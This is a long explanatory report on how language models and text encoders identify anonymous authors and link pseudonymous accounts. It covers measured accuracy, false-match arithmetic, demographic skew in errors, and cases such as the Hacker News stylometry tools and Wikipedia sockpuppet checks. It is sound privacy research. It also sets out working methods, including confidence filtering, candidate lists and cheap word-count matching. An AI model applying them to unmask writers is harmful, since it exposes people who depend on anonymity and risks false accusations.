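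Peer reviewers write about the same specialised subjects in their signed papers, so the models may have partly inferred who was likely to review a paper. The researchers checked this with a separate set of 789 reviews from other fields. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the reviewer 2% of the time when given only the title and abstract of the paper under review, and 28% of the time when given the full review. Most of the evidence therefore came from the review itself, including its content as well as its style, since some reviewers cite their own papers or describe their expertise.

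People seem to be much worse than language models at identifying authors. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* reports that language models can pick out an author from among experts in the same field, using signals that human reviewers cannot reliably detect.

### Reddit users

The tests on Reddit are closer to Ines's case. Desai and colleagues collected 1,258 recent comments from 32 subreddits, each with at least 200 words by the commenter. They left out comments that contained the username, links to personal pages or sensitive disclosures. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of the comments, compared with 17% for Opus 5.5, released less than two months earlier.

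Its accuracy depended strongly on how much the account had written in the same subreddit in the year to May 2026.

| Posts and comments in that subreddit | Comments tested | Correct username |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 13% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33% |
| 201–500 | 223 | 54% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 69% |

The 2% in the first row is one correct answer out of 47, for accounts with no activity in that subreddit during the year. These accounts may have been busy in other subreddits, so the figure doesn't measure the risk to people who post rarely. People who posted occasionally are in the second row, where the model was right about one time in eight.

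The 69% was measured only on comments that were far longer than the Reddit average and came from forums where the same account had already written hundreds of times. A reader on Reddit could have looked at the username, so the result matters for people who write something similar elsewhere, without a name or under a new one. If they also change the subject, as Ines does, accuracy is probably lower, but the Reddit test does not measure by how much.

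Very active users also wrote a large share of the comments in the data. If each user counts equally, Fable 5.2's accuracy falls from 31% to 24%. It identified 26% of the 860 users at least once. Accuracy also varied by subject, from 79% in a forum about the programming language C++ to 13% in one about anthropology. The researchers suggest that AI companies may have included more programming forums in their training data.

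Fable 5.2's stated confidence is a fairly good guide to which of its answers to trust. Across all the recent public texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were correct. That is a recall of about 22% at 87% precision, the measures used in the earlier tests. Only 0.3% of its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more.

Repeating the question also helps identify reliable answers, because Fable 5.2 tended to change its answer when it was guessing. In five runs on 1,240 of the Reddit comments, it gave the same username every time for 404 of them, and 310 of those answers (77%) were correct.

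### Familiarity and reasoning effort

Posting activity is only a rough measure of what a model has learned about someone. Desai and colleagues also gave the models names and usernames without any text, asked them to rate their familiarity with each from 0 to 3, and averaged two ratings per person.

Opus 5.5's ratings were better than posting activity at predicting which accounts it could identify (AUC 0.89 versus 0.78). It identified 44% of the Reddit comments by users with an average rating of at least 1.5, and 4% of those by other users. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy on stories and peer reviews, so the ratings probably reflect how much of a person's writing, or writing about them, is publicly available.

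A model may still identify an author when it rates its own knowledge of that person as low. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026), a self-described minor internet personality, found that Claude denied any knowledge of the name but reliably identified Stevens as the author of newly written text. The ratings help predict results across many people, but a low rating does not guarantee that any one person is safe from identification.

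More reasoning effort mainly endangers people whom a model knows slightly. In a test with 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, the accuracy of Fable 5.2 changed as follows between the lowest and highest settings:

- accounts it rated very familiar: from 88% to 89%
- moderately familiar: from 70% to 85%
- a little familiar: from 8% to 38%
- unfamiliar: from 0% to 8%

The third group contains few accounts. When the researchers compared only the 19 accounts with valid answers at both settings, accuracy rose from 8% to 44%. The rise is large enough to matter even if its exact size is uncertain. Most of it came at the highest setting, so a test that used only lower settings would have missed it.

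The researchers liken this to factual questions, where thinking for longer helps models more with obscure facts than with famous ones. A model may have retained only that some user of a C++ forum dislikes a certain library and writes "imho". Working through the clues in a comment could help it recall the username associated with them.

Another experiment suggests that models can retain a profile of someone's writing style. The researchers gave Opus 5.5 a username and a subreddit, but no sample of the person's writing, and asked it to write two comments in that user's style. They then showed it the comments and asked who wrote them. It named the intended user from at least one imitation for 45% of the 166 accounts that it had rated as familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that it had neither rated as familiar nor identified. The same model wrote and judged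 the imitations, so it may have recognised its own version of a user's style rather than an accurate imitation.

### Memorisation

A model might have memorised a particular text together with its author, which would make the test invalid because the answer was in its training data. It might instead have memorised a writer's habits and interests. It can then identify the author of a text it was not trained on, which is the danger to people who write anonymously.

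The November study rules out the first explanation, memorisation, for most of its data, which consists of reviews that were never published and comments posted after the model's training ended. The strong effect of familiarity supports the second explanation.

The February experiments are harder to interpret because the models may have seen some of the data in training. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training datasets include Hacker News and Reddit but not LinkedIn. They argue that memorisation alone cannot explain their results, because more reasoning effort improved the matches. The November results weaken that argument, since more reasoning effort also helped models recall people they had memorised little about.

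The design of the tests is a better reason to doubt that memorisation explains most of the results. In the experiment with Reddit histories a year apart, the models that chose between accounts saw only short lists of traits, which are harder to recognise than the original posts. Memorisation is harder to rule out in the LinkedIn tests, because the people in them had publicly linked their two profiles, and a model trained on those pages could have learned the connection before the researchers removed it.

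Lermen and colleagues point out that memorisation would not reduce the danger to users of sites in the training data. But it would make the results a poor guide to other sites. If Ines's health forum requires a login and no AI company has collected its posts, a model cannot have learned anything from them. A forum member could still copy her posts and compare them with her main account.

### Whom each method exposes

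Comparing accounts, unlike recognising a writer, requires posts from both of Ines's accounts at the time of the search, whether the comparison uses an encoder or a language model that compares summaries. Someone has to collect those posts, and the search can succeed only if the right account is in the pool. But, as in the benchmark tests, the encoder does not need to have been trained on Ines's writing.

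Recognition requires only one text and access to a strong model, but its success depends almost entirely on whether the model learned about the writer during training. In the test with short stories, Fable 5.2 named the authors of all 34 stories by people with more than 10,000 ratings on the book site Goodreads. For authors with no profile there, it succeeded in 3 of 71 cases.

Recognition therefore mainly threatens people who write a lot in public, such as journalists, bloggers, researchers and the most active members of a forum. A single unsigned complaint about an employer can put them at risk, even if nobody has gathered their other writing. They are probably also more likely than others to be named as the author of something they didn't write, since a model that does not recognise a text is likely to name someone who appears in its training data, as ChatGPT and Gemini did in Piper's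 test.

Comparing posts can link a person's accounts even if no model learned about that person in training. Someone with a few hundred ordinary comments on each of two sites may be safe from recognition, but their accounts may still be easy to match. Comparison can expose a new account as soon as it has enough posts, whereas recognition depends on writing that was already public when the model was trained.

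Ines could be vulnerable to both methods. Her main account has years of public posts, so a model might associate her style with that account's username, and the old concert post would then reveal her name. If the model does not recognise her, someone can still compare the two accounts directly. The methods can also be combined, because a list of possible authors makes recognition easier. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, its accuracy on 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%, although people not on the list wrote about 16% of those reviews.

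## Calculations of false matches in large populations

In nearly all the tests described so far, the right account was in the pool, and the pool had far fewer accounts than a large social media site. A real search may have neither advantage, and false matches can then easily outnumber correct ones, even if the method has a low error rate.

### One true match among 5,000 accounts

In the ban-enforcement test by Khan and colleagues, the best encoder had an equal error rate of 13.2%. At the threshold that gives this rate, it accepts 86.8% of the pairs that share an author and 13.2% of the pairs that do not. Each banned user had one true match among 5,000 accounts, so a search for that user wrongly flags about 660 others, and across such searches roughly one flagged account in 760 is the true match.

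Bayes's rule gives the same result in a form that is easy to apply to other cases:

odds after a match = odds before × (share of true pairs accepted / share of false pairs accepted)

For this encoder, the fraction is 0.868 / 0.132, or about 6.6. Before the comparison, the odds that a given account belongs to the banned user are 1 to 4,999. After a match, they are about 1 to 760.

The same match is much more likely to be correct when there are few candidates, so false matches protect people far less from an acquaintance who already suspects a particular account than from a search of a whole platform. If Ines had mentioned her city and only 50 accounts fitted, the encoder would flag six or seven strangers, and a flagged account would have about a 12% chance of being hers. A colleague who already thought there was a 50% chance that a particular account was hers could be 87% sure after a match,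 provided the suspicion came from clues the encoder does not use.

### Rankings, thresholds and abstention

A list of 660 accounts is too long to act on. An investigator could instead consider only the closest candidate, which limits false matches to one per query. But the true match ranks first only if none of the 4,999 other people's accounts is closer to the query. If even 0.1% of them are closer, about five rank above it. The result therefore depends on the few accounts that most resemble the query, and an equal error rate of 13.2% gives almost no information about them.

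A stricter threshold also shortens the list. At the strict threshold from the earlier example, which finds 30% of banned users and flags 12 innocent accounts per search, about one flagged account in 41 would be a correct match, up from one in 760. Most accusations would still be false. For half of them to be correct, the encoder would have to accept only about one stranger in 17,000.

Checking that a threshold achieves such a low rate is hard. A test with 1,000 accounts yields about 500,000 pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because every account appears in 999 of them. The test therefore measures errors of a few in a million less reliably than the number of pairs suggests. *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) studies populations that contain hubs, which are members that resemble many others. If one account in 10,000 is a hub that wrongly matches 1% of all accounts, hubs cause about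 two false matches per million pairs, yet a test with 1,000 accounts has a 90% chance of including no hub.

Khazem's experiments used images of products, landmarks, birds and cars. The usual method, which sets the threshold from all the non-matching pairs in a test set, produced up to 2.87 times the intended rate of false matches. A statistical bound that should have held for 95% of test sets failed for up to 55% of them. Khazem's alternative also compares the two new items with everything in the test set, which exposes hubs because they score highly against many of the test items. The same figures may not apply to text, but pairs of accounts overlap in the same way as pairs of images.

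The remaining option is to give no answer when the evidence is weak. This requires a measure of confidence that separates queries with a match from queries without one, and embedding similarity can be nearly useless for that. Lermen and colleagues mixed 5,000 Reddit queries that had a match in the pool with 5,000 that had none. Sorting the queries by their similarity to the closest candidate separated the two groups barely better than a random order.

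A language model's stated confidence can work much better, though it depends on the model. In the single-text tests by Desai and colleagues, wrong names given with at least 80% confidence made up 0.4% of answers from Claude Opus 5.5 and about the same share from Claude Fable 5.2, but 3.3% from Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek had the highest average confidence of the models tested and the lowest accuracy. An investigator who relied on its confidence would accuse far more innocent people than one who relied on Claude's.

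### When the match may be absent

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision when only some queries have a match:

precision = π·TPR / [π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR]

It has four ingredients:

- π, the prior, is the share of queries that have a match in the pool.
- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of queries with a match for which the method names the right account. It is the same as recall.
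- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of queries with a match for which the method names a wrong account.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of queries without a match for which the method names anyone at all.

The fraction is the number of correct answers divided by the number of all answers. FMR here is a share of queries, whereas the false match rate in the ban-enforcement test was a share of pairs.

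Suppose a method has a TPR of 0.5, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.01, and someone runs it on 100,000 accounts.

| Prior (π) | Correct names | Wrong names, match in pool | Wrong names, no match in pool | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 500 | 900 | 78% |
| 0.01 | 500 | 50 | 990 | 32% |
| 0.001 | 50 | 5 | 999 | 5% |

The method is equally accurate in every row. As matches become rarer, the number of correct identifications falls, while accounts without a match still produce 900 to 1,000 wrong ones. An FPIR of 1% is also harder to achieve than it sounds, because with 5,000 candidates per query it allows only about one false acceptance in 500,000 comparisons, if the comparisons are independent.

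A careful attacker would respond to a low prior by raising the threshold. To find out how much this would reduce recall, Lermen and colleagues ran 5,000 queries with a match and 5,000 without, using their split Reddit histories. They measured the three rates and calculated precision for different values of π. They left out the tournament because its outcome would change with the mix of queries.

When every query had a match, embedding search followed by selection by a language model found 47.8% of matches at 90% precision. Recall fell as the share of queries with a match (π) fell, but it levelled off at about 9%, even when only one query in 10,000 had a match. Lermen and colleagues call this trend surprising and conjecture that such methods can find some people even where almost nobody is identifiable.

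The levelling off probably reflects the size of the test. At a prior of one in 10,000 and a recall of 9%, a million queries yield nine correct names. A precision of 90% allows only one wrong name, so the FPIR must be about one in a million. With 5,000 unmatched queries, the lowest rate above zero that the test could register was one in 5,000. The 9% must therefore come from a threshold at which the method made no false identifications in the test. When FPIR is zero, the last term of the formula disappears and π cancels out, so the calculated precision is the same however rare matches are.

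Even with no errors in 5,000 attempts, the true error rate could be as high as 0.06%, by the usual 95% limit. A million queries would then produce about 600 wrong names alongside the nine right ones, a precision of 1.5%. At that error rate, precision would reach 90% only if at least 6% of queries had a match. The result is good evidence about searches where matches are fairly common, but the 9% figure is a guess for searches where they are much rarer.

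### Larger pools

Lermen and colleagues varied the size of the pool separately, keeping a match in it for every query. The table shows recall at 90% precision for the LinkedIn profiles and Hacker News accounts. The last three rows are extrapolations.

| Candidates | Search and reasoning | Embedding search alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 68.3% | 47.6% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 40.3% |
| 30,000 | 59.0% | 35.1% |
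| 89,000 | 55.2% | 26.6% |
| 1 million | 45.1% | 12.1% |
| 10 million | 36.2% | 0% |
| 100 million | 27.4% | 0% |

The extrapolated figures for search and reasoning come from a straight line fitted to the measured results, where N is the number of candidates:

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

Every tenfold increase in the candidate pool lowers recall by about nine percentage points. For the Reddit histories, where the largest measured pool had 10,000 accounts, extending a similar line gives about 35% recall among a million candidates. The researchers call this extrapolation coarse and warn of large margins of error.

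Face recognition shows why accuracy falls with pool size. According to research reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), adding people to a gallery leaves the right person's score almost unchanged but makes a strong lookalike more likely. In one of the studies it cites, first-place accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size as the gallery grew from 1,000 to 64,000 people. A larger pool is also likely to make the errors more convincing, since the closest match among a million strangers will resemble Ines more than the closest among a thousand.

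A line that fits a method's accuracy at the measured group sizes can still give wrong predictions for larger groups. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, give the example of a method that identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000. A straight line through those points, with group size on a logarithmic scale, predicts 61% for a group of 10,000. Their own model, which allows accuracy to fall slowly at first and then steeply, predicts 21%.

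They tested this model on 476 accuracy curves for many kinds of identification, and it did much better than simple curves. For matching by machine learning, its typical error was about 10 points when the real population was ten times larger than the largest one measured, 18 points at a hundred times and 23 points at a thousand times. Simple curves were off by about 17 to 26 points at ten times, and the researchers report that straight lines of the kind Lermen and colleagues used also have large errors.

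A million accounts is about eleven times the measured pool of 89,000, so the estimate of 45% could easily be off by 10 or 20 points. A hundred million is more than a thousand times the measured pool, and the 27% estimate is little better than a guess. The line for embedding search falls below zero at about seven million candidates, which is impossible, so it must bend before then. The comparison with Rocher and colleagues is imperfect because they forecast the share of people a method identifies when it always names someone, rather than recall at a fixed precision.

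A forecast for one method may also be a poor guide to another. Rocher and colleagues expect the accuracy of authorship matching to fall quickly in groups larger than 100 to 1,000 people, but they expect one face recognition system to identify 62% of people on Earth from a single photograph. Their authorship forecast, however, is based on one older method, tested on 500 authors. Using only text, the encoder from Khan and colleagues still ranked the right account in its top eight about half the time, in a pool more than 200 times as large.

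In practice, the prior also tends to rise with pool size. A small forum has few strangers to confuse with Ines, but it probably does not include her other account. A site with a million members has more lookalikes but is more likely to include it. If the bigger search raised the prior from 1% to 50%, it would include fifty times as many true matches, while the extrapolation suggests that recall would fall by only about a third. An attacker with no idea where to look may therefore do better with the larger pool.

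### Who is wrongly accused

False matches are unlikely to affect everyone equally. The hypothetical hub from earlier, which wrongly matches 1% of all accounts, would turn up in about ten of 1,000 unrelated searches, while most accounts would turn up in none. An average error rate does not show this difference. Rocher and colleagues point out that a system with 99% accuracy still misidentifies 1% of people, who may always come from the same group.

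In *(Un)fair Mistakes on Social Media*, Wyss and Overdorf (2026) tested whether errors depend on gender, age or native language. They collected English comments by Reddit users who state one of these traits in the label beside their username. The data include 2,991 women, 2,842 men and 1,149 people who describe themselves as trans, as well as 161 native and 250 non-native speakers of English. For age, they compared people born in 1968–1972 with people born in 1999–2003.

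The classifier counts hand-chosen features, such as short sequences of characters, words and parts of speech. It was trained on about 5,000 words by each of 4, 8 or 16 suspects, then attributed a new comment of at least 128 words to one of them, with no option to abstain.

Wyss and Overdorf found no sign of bias when the true author was among the suspects. Accuracy stayed nearly the same whatever the mix of groups. With 16 suspects, for example, it was around 70% whether they were mostly men or mostly women. No group's comments were significantly more likely than another's to be attributed to the wrong person.

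In the third experiment, they removed the true author from the suspects, so every answer was wrong, and tested whether the classifier chose someone from the author's own group more often than someone from the other group. They balanced the suspects so that a random choice would favour neither group. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if group membership had no effect.

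| Author of the comment | 4 suspects | 8 suspects | 16 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.05 |
| Man | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.05 |
| Born 1968–1972 | < 0.05 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Born 1999–2003 | > 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.01 |
| Native English speaker (others have various first languages) | < 0.05 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
| Non-native speaker (various first languages) | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |
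| Native English speaker (others share one first language) | < 0.05 | < 0.05 | < 0.05 |
| Non-native speaker (all share one first language) | < 0.01 | < 0.01 | < 0.01 |

The difference is significant at the 5% level in 23 of the 24 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about one significant result. The classifier tended to misattribute women's comments to other women and younger people's comments to other younger people. When all the non-native speakers had the same first language, it confused them with one another more than it confused native speakers with one another. On a forum where most foreign members are German, for instance, a German member would run a greater risk of being wrongly matched to another German's posts.

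A p-value measures how hard a difference is to explain by chance, not how large it is, and the paper shows the sizes only in box plots. The evidence is weakest for native English speakers, because the paper's discussion describes some of the results with p-values below 0.05 as no clear difference.

The first two experiments could miss this pattern because they produce a different kind of mistake. When the true author is among the candidates, the classifier mostly fails on comments that are unlike that person's usual writing. In a sample Wyss and Overdorf checked, misclassified comments were farther from their author's average than correctly classified ones (0.95 against 0.84 on their measure of distance). When the true author is absent, the classifier has to assign even a typical comment to someone else, and the closest remaining writer often has a similar background.

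This matters for account linking because in practice the true author is often missing from the candidate pool. If Ines had no account on the discussion site, a system that behaved like this classifier and always named someone would be more likely to pick another woman than a man. A shared gender, like a shared hobby, would then be weak evidence that the match was correct.

It is uncertain how far the finding extends to neural encoders and large pools. The suspect lists had at most 16 people, all active users with thousands of words of English. The classifier also counts words, so some of the effect may come from topics that members of a group tend to discuss. Wyss and Overdorf avoided LUAR because its Reddit training data seemed to overlap with theirs. An encoder could plausibly show the same effect more strongly, especially one like *IDIOLEX*, which is trained to place writers from the same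 region close together.

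## Linking observed outside the laboratory

In most of the tests so far, researchers knew the right answers or worked with accounts that their owners had openly connected. In November 2022, a programmer ran account linking on all of Hacker News without asking its members. Anyone could type in a username from the forum and see the 20 members whose writing was most similar. costco (2022), in *Using stylometry to find HN users with alternate accounts*, said the aim was mostly to show how easy this is and how it can erode privacy online.

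### A public search tool for second accounts

The site compared accounts by word and character frequencies, without a neural encoder. It measured how often each member used the 200 most common English words, the 200 most common two-word phrases and the 200 most common three-word phrases. It did the same for sequences of one, two and three characters, which gave 1,200 frequencies per account. It then ranked other accounts by the cosine similarity of their frequencies to the member's, with a perfect match scoring 1.

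Hacker News suits this approach. Its archive is public, and costco noted that every comment posted there fits in the memory of a mid-range gaming laptop. Members tend to write long posts, and one commenter estimated that only about 100,000 accounts were active. Renting a server for the day cost $8. To limit false matches, costco left out accounts with fewer than 10,000 characters (roughly 1,800 words), although the method had worked fairly well with 3,000 to 5,000 characters.

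Many members looked themselves up and reported what they found. In the table, a mutual match means each account appeared in the other's list.

| What the member said about their accounts | What the site returned |
|---|---|
| About ten earlier accounts | All of them, among many false matches |
| Many earlier accounts | 13 of them, with scores from 0.36 to 0.49 |
| A second account in a deliberately artificial style | The second account |
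| A second account used for a few comments | The main account came first in a search from the second, but the second was missing in a search from the main |
| Several other accounts | None of them |
| No other account | 19 mutual matches, all scoring above 0.6 |

The scores of real matches and strangers overlapped so much that a threshold of 0.6 would have missed all 13 of one person's old accounts and flagged 19 strangers as second accounts of someone who had none. A member with an unusual style may have no close neighbours except their own other accounts, while a member with a common style has dozens. The fourth row has a similar explanation, since the main account can be the second account's nearest neighbour even if 20 strangers are closer to the main account than the second one is.

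Mutual matches were more reliable than the rest, but one member who checked some estimated that only about 30% were correct.

Many false matches had something in common with the person searched. A Russian speaker's list included several usernames that looked Russian, and an Italian programmer was matched with people who had Spanish names. Another member's closest match was a former colleague, whose own list consisted of people the two had worked with. Someone else found their twin. Wyss and Overdorf later measured a classifier's similar tendency to attribute text to people from the true author's group when the author was not among the candidates. Such errors are easy to believe. If a company searched for the author of a complaint and the tool returned the author's colleague, the colleague would look like a plausible suspect.

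A person's role on the site could also cause false matches. In *What are the implications of Hacker News alt accounts being revealed?*, the site's moderator reported that none of the tool's matches for their account were right. The moderator thought the tool was mostly finding other accounts that often posted links to old discussions.

### Searching for other people

Members also searched for other people. One entered the account of someone who had become notorious elsewhere and had stopped posting. Several accounts scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and the three the commenter read seemed to belong to the same person under new names. The commenter withheld the username, but another reader took two guesses to find an account that fitted the description.

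Reading the posts was a partly independent check on the tool's matches. Someone objected that the check was circular because the tool had matched the accounts on the same posts, but the tool counted common words and short sequences, so an opinion or a remark about the writer's past was largely new evidence.

Other commenters argued about whether a certain account belonged to a well-known member. Supporters pointed to shared subjects and turns of phrase, while sceptics replied that many people on the site imitate that member. The only evidence for the match was resemblance. Yet the following year, *Linking Alt Accounts* (2023) listed it among the matches the tool had identified, which shows how a plausible guess can become an accepted fact without any new evidence.

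The site had gone offline by April 2025. While it was still running, costco mentioned having removed some sample searches over privacy concerns, being hesitant to publish the code, and not planning to keep the site up forever. These remarks suggest a motive for closing it, but the actual reason is unknown.

### Later tests on public forums

In April 2025 the programmer antirez published a new version of the tool, and grep_it (2025) started a Hacker News discussion of it, *Reproducing Hacker News writing style fingerprinting*. This version counted only about 350 common words, using a 10-gigabyte archive of comments up to 2023. When antirez tried 10,000 words instead, the results reflected people's interests more than their style.

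Linking accounts had come to require very little computing time. Another programmer reproduced the idea with a few database queries. Building a profile of every member took 27 seconds, and searching the profiles took about a twentieth of a second.

Members again reported mixed results. One who changes accounts every year or two found three old accounts among the top four results. Another found three of about six, while others found none. antirez judged the method poor at finding real second accounts, because people often write too little in them. That limitation would protect someone who opens an account for a single confession, but not Ines if she has posted on the health forum for years.

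*Linking Alt Accounts* describes a similar test on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites with overlapping members. The blogger jefftk trained a program on half of the data, tested it on the other half, and found that it could consistently link accounts. The program also found at least one secret account that jefftk already knew about.

That secret account is unusually good evidence because its owner had not made the connection public and the blogger knew of it independently. But it is only one case, and the blogger has published neither the code nor the probabilities. The post includes no accuracy figure for the larger test, which compared two halves of each account.

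These three projects show that an attacker needs few resources to link accounts on a forum with a public archive. None relied on a large organisation, and the Hacker News tools worked without a neural network. In the Reddit tests by Khan and colleagues, an encoder found far more matches than word counts did, so an encoder might also link accounts that these tools missed.

However, each search covered accounts on only one site or two closely related ones. To link Ines's accounts, someone would first have to copy posts from the health forum.

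### Why confirmed matches give no error rate

Public announcements by people whose second accounts were found by a tool are not enough to work out its success rate, because the number of users who had second accounts is also needed. Suppose 40 people make such announcements. If 50 of the people who tried the tool had second accounts, it found at least 80% of them. If 400 did, the announcements account for only 10%, and the other 360 may be misses or people who kept quiet.

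Usually only an account's owner can confirm a match, and an owner with something to hide has good reason to deny it or say nothing. After two Hacker News members agreed that their accounts were a false match, one joked that they would say so even if the match were correct. Some people who confirmed a match created a new account to do so. Surprising successes are also more interesting to report than failures, although many members did report false matches.

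Some of the successes are also less informative than others. Several people had replaced an old account with a new one and continued to discuss the same subjects. One member's best match was their own former username. Hacker News had moved the comments to the new name, but its data feed still listed some under the old one, so that match is in effect a split-account test. The account written in an artificial style is better evidence about concealment. Its owner had mainly varied the sentence structure, which only partly affects counts of short phrases.

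The tool also excluded accounts below a minimum length. An account with 3,000 characters could not appear in the results, so its owner could not report a match. If someone complained that the tool had missed an account, the account may have been too short to be included rather than incorrectly matched.

For the same reasons, the reports cannot show that the methods are harmless. Some matches were confirmed and others denied, so a simple method can link some real accounts but also produces false matches. Measuring how often each happens would require a sample of members chosen before the search and reliable knowledge of all their accounts.

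### Sockpuppet investigations on Wikipedia

Wikipedia is the best-documented institution that uses writing style to link accounts. Its editors settle many questions by consensus, so one person with several accounts, known as sockpuppets, can create a false majority. Editors who suspect someone present their evidence to an administrator, who may also consult technical logs. A small group of trusted volunteers, called CheckUsers, can see the internet addresses and browser details behind an account.

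Since at least 2022, some CheckUsers have also had a tool that compares language. Ladsgroup, a volunteer who builds tools for CheckUsers, reported in *Privacy on Wikipedia in the cyberpunk future* (2022) that several language editions were using it, and described it as a simple language-analysis system that draws graphs to help a person decide. This documents the use of writing style on real accounts, but not of learned embeddings.

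The essay argues that tools for linking accounts could reduce the need to look at private data. But outsiders can use these tools too, because anyone can download and compare Wikipedia's edits and discussions, unlike its technical logs. Local communities could forbid blocks based on such an analysis, but they cannot stop a government or company from running one.

A second tool relied on behaviour instead of wording. Wikimedia (2020), the organisation behind Wikipedia, began developing a system that lists editors similar to a given account. The prototype used the pages people edited and details such as the time of day. Its deployment was on hold as of July 2023. In a sample of 996 known sockpuppet groups, shared pages alone connected all the accounts in 59% of groups. Investigators may have caught these groups partly because the accounts edited the same pages, so the share may be lower among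 undetected groups.

The choice of evidence also affects who gets exposed. Wikipedia allows some people to keep a second account private, for example to avoid harassment, and advises them not to edit the same subjects from both accounts. A tool that looks for shared pages will tend not to link the accounts of people who follow this advice, but one that compares writing style still can.

In *Detecting Sockpuppetry on Wikipedia Using Meta-Learning*, Raszewski and De Kock (2025) tested learned embeddings on past sockpuppet investigations. Earlier projects had trained one model on many merged cases. Such a model learns how sockpuppets write in general, so it is poor at recognising one particular person from a few short texts. Raszewski and De Kock instead trained an encoder to adapt quickly to each new case.

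In their method, a copy of the encoder trains briefly on one past investigation. The original encoder then moves a fifth of the way towards the copy:

new weights = old weights + 0.2 × (copy's weights − old weights)

The process repeats with thousands of investigations, none of which determines the result alone. The encoder ends up with weights that need only a little more training to adapt to a new writer.

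For each of 1,355 test cases, the model trained on edits from the account with the most edits in a sockpuppet group, along with edits by uninvolved people. It was then tested on distinguishing the group's other accounts from uninvolved editors who had worked on the same articles during the same period. Its only inputs were the article's title and the short note an editor writes to describe a change.

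| How the encoder was trained | Precision | Recall | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| On merged past cases, then on the new case | 51% | 75% | 0.63 |
| On the new case alone | 60% | 70% | 0.68 |
| With the new method, then on the new case | 69% | 71% | 0.79 |

The new method mainly reduced false accusations. Two earlier studies had reported better overall scores, but they trained their models on a mixture of accounts from each group. If an owner had changed style between accounts, the model could learn that change in training. An investigator with only one suspect account could not train a model this way.

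The precision of 69% depends on the share of edits made by sockpuppets, which was about a third in the test data. If that share were one in a hundred, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%. These figures apply to single edits, and combining the results for all of an account's edits might be more reliable.

About 24% of the edits had no descriptive note, and sockpuppets made 64% of those. A missing note was therefore a sign of a sockpuppet, but it also led the model to flag other editors who never write notes as possible sockpuppets.

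Raszewski and De Kock conclude that their system cannot replace human investigators, but could add evidence to an open case or suggest accounts for them to examine. The language tool documented in use on Wikipedia is simpler than the learned embeddings that researchers are studying.

Even Wikipedia's extensive public records do not give a rate of false accusations. Raszewski and De Kock found it impractical to establish what share of accused accounts turned out to be sockpuppets, because Wikipedia does not archive the cases of falsely accused users together.

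### Ban evasion on commercial platforms

Linking a banned user to an account they later open under another name is a slightly different problem, because the new account appears after the old one has stopped posting. Khan and colleagues simulated this with ordinary Reddit accounts, but their experiment does not show how Reddit enforces bans.

Wyss and Overdorf write that authorship attribution is "increasingly being used" to detect sockpuppets and link malicious accounts. The examples they cite are research papers, which show that a platform could do this. Learned embeddings are therefore well studied as a way to detect ban evasion on commercial platforms, but these papers give grounds only to suspect that the platforms use them.

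A platform needs learned embeddings less than an outsider does, because it can also compare internet addresses, devices and email addresses. These may link two accounts before the new one has posted anything. Writing style is most useful to a platform when a banned user has changed all three. An outsider usually has only the public posts, so embeddings may be their main source of evidence.

### Accounts on darknet markets

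Darknet markets are trading sites, often for illegal goods, that people reach through the anonymity network Tor. When one market closes, many of its users move to another, and investigators lose track of them.

In *SYSML* (2021), Maneriker, He and Parthasarathy trained an encoder on forum posts from four darknet markets, including Silk Road. They built on Andrews and Bishop's encoder, and gave it the text of up to five posts at a time, the day of the week and information about where on the forum each person posted. They derived the information about where people posted from a network of users, posts, threads and subforums, training the encoder to place closely connected parts of the network near one another. The system's mean reciprocal rank was up to 2.5 times that of earlier methods.

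To train an encoder to compare accounts across markets, the researchers needed examples of people known to have moved between them. They looked for accounts that had posted the same PGP key, a public code used to send its owner encrypted messages. People also repost the keys of well-known sellers, so the researchers checked each pair by hand. This gave them about 100 reliable labels, including 33 pairs of accounts that belonged to the same person.

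These 33 pairs are real accounts on different sites, but a seller who keeps the same key on a new market presumably wants old customers to recognise it. The pairs would not include the people who tried hardest to break with their past. Maneriker and colleagues also had no general record of which accounts shared an owner, so they measured accuracy by matching samples from the same username.

Researchers have applied embeddings to real posts from darknet forums, but the study does not establish that police have used them to find anyone. Wyss and Overdorf cite a separate 2020 research project that linked dark web accounts to accounts on the ordinary web.

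### Intelligence agencies and police

Agarwal and colleagues ran their tests on texts from HIATUS, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The tests show that researchers study learned embeddings for intelligence purposes, but they are not evidence that an agency has linked real accounts this way.

Several people in the 2022 Hacker News discussion assumed that intelligence services already link pseudonymous accounts, reasoning that stylometry is old, cheap and useful to them. That argument makes the suspicion plausible, but it is not evidence of which methods the services use or how often they succeed.

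An older police case, which members recalled in costco's thread, shows more clearly how writing can help identify someone. In 1995 American newspapers published a long manifesto by an unknown serial bomber. The bomber's brother noticed that its phrasing resembled that of old family letters. A former FBI profiler compared the manifesto with the suspect's letters and estimated a probability of more than 60% that the same person wrote them, and a second team's estimate was higher. An FBI profiler then compared the manifesto with an essay the suspect had written in 1971. This analysis, together with facts about the bombings, supported a request for a search warrant.

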